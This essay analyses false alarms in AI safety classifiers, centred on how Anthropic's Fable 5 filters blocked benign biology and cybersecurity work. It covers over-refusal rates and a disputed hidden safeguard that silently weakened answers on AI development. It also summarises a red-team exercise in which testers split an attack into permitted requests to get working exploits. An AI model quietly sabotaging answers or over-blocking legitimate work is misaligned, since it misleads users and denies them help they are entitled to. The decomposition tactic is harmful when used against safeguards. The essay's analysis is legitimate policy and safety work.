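Suppose a request may belong to a distillation campaign of 16 million exchanges, the total that Anthropic reported in February 2026. If the whole campaign does $160 million of harm, each exchange accounts for $10. If blocking an honest data analyst also costs $10, the provider should block the request only when it is more likely than not to be adversarial.

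A single blocking threshold of 1 per cent would be badly wrong for both kinds of prompt. It would let through a virus question with a 0.9 per cent chance of coming from an attacker, which carries an expected harm of $90,000. It would also block a data-analysis prompt with a 1.1 per cent chance of coming from a distiller, which would prevent an expected 11 cents of harm at an expected cost to honest customers of $9.89.

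The harm from distillation may be much greater than $160 million. Anthropic argues that companies have released distilled models without comparable safeguards, and that these models could therefore help people do serious harm in biology and cybersecurity. In February, Anthropic added that undetected distillation leads people to conclude wrongly that export controls on chips have failed. If such effects brought the harm to $16 billion, each exchange would account for $1,000 of it, and the threshold for distillation would fall to 1 per cent. The estimate of harm from weapons could also be a thousand times too high, in which case the threshold for weapons would rise to about 1 in 1,000. Even with both changes, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of ten.

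The weapons case also shows why a provider might block a whole subject. If one biology request in a million came from an attacker, and the provider couldn't tell which one from the text, blocking all of them would prevent as much harm as it caused. Anthropic came close to doing this in June 2026.

### Fable 5's filters from June to September

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that more than 95 per cent of sessions had no such fallback, but acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus.

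Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research and the model could now do more of the work. In one test, the unrestricted version of the model did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

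Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why it is hard to infer a request's purpose from its subject. Producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, expecting many false alarms.

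In a small test from June, seconds0 put 120 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 (*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*). Opus answered all of them, while Fable's classifiers blocked 43.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
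| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. seconds0 concludes that the classifier treated school biology more harshly than virology, but a gap as large as 15 to 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten. The difference between the life sciences and subjects such as mathematics is much too large to be due to chance.

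Larger tests showed the same concentration. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8 per cent of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable did answer the 15 computer-security questions for seconds0, but those tested textbook knowledge, and Anthropic had aimed its classifier at offensive tasks such as exploiting vulnerabilities.

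The harm from a false alarm also depended on how the product handled it. A student using an app might barely notice an alarm that would stop a company's overnight analysis. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic (2026) says that its web, desktop and mobile apps switched to Opus automatically and told the user. The API blocked the request by default and returned a reason, unless the developer had set up a fallback. In the coding tool that seconds0 used, a blocked question produced an error, and seconds0 warns that one such error can halt a larger job shared by several agents.

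On 7 August Anthropic released a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its tests, averaged across its products. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. People asking about laboratory results, symptoms or schoolwork saw far fewer fallbacks, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical tasks. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

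Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with the same biology safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model's cybersecurity classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Because the new model was better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and continued to block some benign work. It newly allowed searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which it considers a more common target for attackers.

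To measure the effect on defenders, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. The system card also has a table in which Fable 5.1 refuses 0 per cent of benign requests through the API. Anthropic ran that test without the production classifiers, so the figure is not the false positive rate that customers experience.

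Catching the attacks that safeguards still miss would cause more false alarms. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and reported 11 possible failures. In ten of them, the testers had split the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic allows. Only four of those sessions led to a working exploit, each with help from a second, weaker model. A classifier that judged each request by its text could have blocked these requests only by refusing defenders the same help.

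### Why an average hides the people most affected

A fallback in 5 per cent of sessions could mean that every customer gets one about once every 20 sessions, or that a few customers get one in every session. Suppose 100,000 people use Fable equally often. If 4,000 of them are life scientists who get a fallback every time, and the other 96,000 get one in 1 per cent of sessions, the average is about 5 per cent.

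If half the life scientists then give up on Fable, the average falls to 3 per cent, although the classifier hasn't changed. A provider that watches only the average would see an improvement. It needs to measure the rate for each profession and count the people who have left.

The 85 per cent reduction in August could hide the same problem. If 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks had concerned health questions and homework, and 15 had concerned professional research, removing only the first group would produce the whole reduction, and researchers would get as many fallbacks as before. Anthropic's description of what still triggers the classifier suggests that some users did benefit more than others.

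Anthropic's definition of a false positive also leaves out some of the harm to honest users. Anthropic counts a flag as a false positive if the request is outside what the classifier is meant to block. The classifier is meant to block dual-use toxicology, so Anthropic can count blocking an honest toxicologist as correct, even though it is a false alarm by the usual measure. A classifier can therefore have a very low false positive rate on Anthropic's definition while blocking most requests from one profession.

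### The dispute over hidden safeguards

Fable 5 notified users when its classifiers for cybersecurity, biology or distillation triggered. At launch, it did not notify them when a fourth safeguard detected work on developing frontier AI models, such as building training infrastructure or designing specialised chips. Fable still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic could do this by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or making small adjustments to its weights. Willison, a software developer, believed that Anthropic had never announced such silent interventions before.

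Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The effect on those organisations could be large. If they sent 0.1 per cent of the traffic, Anthropic would be weakening 30 per cent of the answers they received.

Anthropic disclosed the policy in one paragraph of the 319-page system card, and criticism began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work without being told. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected that it would hamper people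 who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

The next day, Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes its explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, and that takes time to build. It had used a hidden safeguard so that it could aim it more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. It warned that a visible one would produce more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

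A visible fallback shows an adversary which variations of a request trigger it, so the provider has to block a wider range of requests to compensate. Hidden defences have a real advantage here. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts this reasoning but still considers the hidden policy much worse. Once users know that Anthropic may be weakening answers, anyone who gets a strange result in machine learning may suspect sabotage. He would prefer a visible fallback even if it affected ten times as many requests, because those affected would know and everyone else could trust their answers.

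Secretly weakened responses can also corrupt research. Suppose a scientist asks Fable to implement two training methods and compares the results. If the safeguard weakens the code for one of them, she may publish the false conclusion that the method doesn't work. A refusal would have delayed her by an hour, but this error could mislead everyone who relies on her paper. She also can't appeal, because she doesn't know the safeguard was triggered.

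A hidden defence may not stay hidden from the people it targets. According to the US security agencies, Chinese companies already check for such defences. A laboratory with many accounts can compare the answers each account receives or test them against another model, but an individual researcher may not have the time or money to do this. The agencies also advise altering answers to suspected distillers. When the suspicion is wrong, the objection to Fable's hidden safeguard applies to this advice too.

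Anthropic kept the restriction after making it visible. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic gave national security as part of the reason, because it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips. Anthropic's terms also forbid customers to build competing models with Claude. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. thezvi thinks Anthropic has legitimate reasons for the restriction, some of them competitive. The competitive reasons matter for the threshold, because a miss that loses Anthropic a sale doesn't harm society in the way that a biological attack does.

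### Choosing a response in proportion to the evidence

A provider that suspects misuse can respond with much less than a ban. A response that prevents a share *s* of the harm is better than doing nothing when *psM* > (1 − *p*)*F*. The provider should choose the stronger of two responses only if the extra harm it prevents outweighs the extra harm it does to innocent people.

Suppose an account may be running a fraud that would cause $10,000 of harm. Each response becomes the best choice at a different probability of fraud, given the invented costs and effects below.

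| Response | Cost to an innocent customer | Share of harm prevented | Best response once *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the activity for later review | $0.10 | 10% | 0.01% |
| Delay the answer for a second check | $1 | 30% | 0.05% |
| Fall back to a weaker model | $5 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Refuse | $20 | 60% | 1.5% |
| Ban the account | $5,000 | 90% | 62% |

A ban is better than doing nothing once *p* exceeds 36 per cent, but it is better than a refusal only once *p* exceeds 62 per cent, because a refusal already prevents most of the harm and hurts innocent users far less. A provider that compares a ban only with doing nothing will therefore ban too many people.

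When a false alarm sends an honest customer's request to a weaker model, it can also lower the quality of answers to harmless follow-up questions. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* explains that after an automatic fallback in the API, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This saves the customer from paying for repeated refusals. If the fallback model is overloaded, the customer gets a refusal instead of a weaker answer.

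Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests. It resumed these charges on 24 September 2026 and described them the following month as a way to make repeated attempts to extract Claude's reasoning more expensive. According to Xu, Anthropic charges only where a safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1 per cent. The guide lists three such categories: biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests that it blocks before Claude has written anything. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the request and the text already written, whatever the category. If a request falls back to another model, the customer may have to pay for both.

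At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked prompt of 1,000 tokens costs 1 cent. The laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests to find a way to extract Claude's reasoning would have paid about $120 if each prompt were that long, which would hardly deter it. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.1 per cent of an honest customer's 100,000 prompts of the same length, the customer would lose $1. The charge is more noticeable for long prompts, since a blocked request with 500,000 tokens of code or documents could cost $5.

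Ordinary software can trigger the reasoning classifier as well. A developer might ask Claude to fill in a "reasoning" field before each answer, perhaps so that an auditor can check a decision. The classifier may flag this as an attempt to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the developer has to change the prompt and bears the burden of each refusal until then. A toxicologist bears a similar burden when the biology classifier blocks her work as intended, even though she has done nothing wrong.

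### Wrongful bans and appeals

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn users, slow or limit their access, or suspend or terminate their accounts if it suspects a violation. Suspicion without proof is a reasonable basis for a warning but a riskier one for a ban. If a provider mistakes an employer's 300 staff accounts for a coordinated campaign and bans them, one error may stop 300 people from working.

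Anthropic's published figures allow only a rough estimate of the number of wrongful bans. In the second half of 2025, it overturned about 3.3 per cent of the bans that users appealed. If that rate held for all 1.45 million bans in the period, about 47,000 were wrongful. The true number could be lower, because innocent people have more reason to appeal, or higher, if Anthropic wrongly rejected some appeals.

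Anthropic could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of banned accounts, including those whose owners never appealed. If reviewers who did not know the original decision examined 2,000 accounts and found that 66 were innocent, the estimate would be 3.3 per cent, give or take about 0.8 percentage points. The reviewers still could not settle cases like the insurer's, in which even the full record doesn't reveal the purpose.

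People can also report a single blocked request. After the June dispute, Anthropic directed users to feedback buttons in its apps and coding tool, and to an appeal form for the API. It uses these reports to adjust its classifiers, which helps future users, but someone with a deadline the same day still has to make do with Opus.

A provider has mixed incentives to correct these errors. If it wrongly blocks a scientist, her research is delayed, but the provider loses revenue only if she leaves. It may also keep earning money from an abuser it fails to stop, while others suffer the harm. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The estimate comes from Anthropic's filing for a planned share sale, in which the company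 warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth.

That figure suggests that rule-breaking isn't rare when measured by revenue, though it covers many offences less serious than weapons development. That revenue also gives Anthropic a financial reason to be lenient with its largest customers. But a catastrophe traced to Claude could destroy the company's reputation, which gives it a reason to be stricter about weapons than the burden on honest biologists alone would justify. Neither incentive reliably leads to the best threshold for society.

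### The privacy cost of monitoring everyone

Retaining traffic affects every customer, not just the people a detector wrongly flags. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It promised to use the data only for safety, log every time an employee looked at it, and delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

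Anthropic gave two reasons for keeping past requests. It needs them to recognise attacks spread over many exchanges, and to find and reduce false positives. The second reason creates a trade-off between accuracy and privacy, because a provider can learn how often it wrongly blocks honest people only by examining their requests. For its tests of Fable 5.1, Anthropic had a language model grade samples of real traffic and combined the results in a way meant to preserve privacy. This means fewer people read private conversations, but the company still has to store them.

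The privacy lost by retaining a request may be tiny, but retention affects far more requests than false alarms do. If a classifier wrongly blocks one request in 2,000, and customers value the privacy lost through retention at 1 cent per request, retention costs honest customers as much in total as false alarms would at $20 each. The cost could be much higher for a law firm or hospital with strict duties of confidentiality, and some may be unable to use the model at all.

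Anthropic has since relaxed the data retention rule for some businesses. When it launched Fable 5.1, it announced a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure controlled entirely by the customer, and planned to introduce it in phases starting later in the autumn. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the model with no data retention. This protects their privacy, but gives Anthropic less evidence for connecting suspicious requests or discovering that it has been blocking honest ones. Smaller customers who don't qualify must still accept retention or use another model.

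### Strict filters as the price of release

Supporters of broad filters argue that without them, the public would have got Fable later or not at all. thezvi points out that Anthropic was never going to give the public the unrestricted model, so he thinks users who dislike falling back to Opus in 5 per cent of sessions should compare that with having Opus in all of them. Anthropic makes the same argument about biology, estimating that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access to Fable by weeks or months.

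The argument is convincing for most users. If Anthropic had waited until the August classifier was ready, everyone would have gone without Fable for about two months. Releasing it in June gave programmers and historians a better model, while biologists could still use Opus. When Fable refused a biologist's request in the apps, she automatically got Opus's answer. The argument is less convincing for API customers whose software failed when Fable refused a request, though they too could have kept using Opus.

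But the argument could justify almost any filter, since even a model that answered only questions about chess would be an addition to Opus. It shows that a strict release can be better than no release, but not that Anthropic's classifier was the best it could have built by June. The rapid improvement afterwards suggests that much of the strictness came from a lack of time, which makes the false alarms easier to justify as temporary than as permanent.

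The argument also holds only if users know which model they are getting. A user who relied on a secretly weakened answer about AI development was worse off than with Opus, because she believed she had Fable's best work. The argument doesn't apply to a wrongful ban, because a ban takes away the older model as well.

Whether the June filter was stricter than necessary depends on how many dangerous requests each version would have let through. When Anthropic announced the August update, it reported checking that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate for either version. If both versions miss equally few dangerous requests, the update helped biology users without reducing safety. If the new one misses more, Anthropic accepted a greater risk of catastrophe in exchange for fewer false alarms, and people who have never used Claude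 bear part of that risk.
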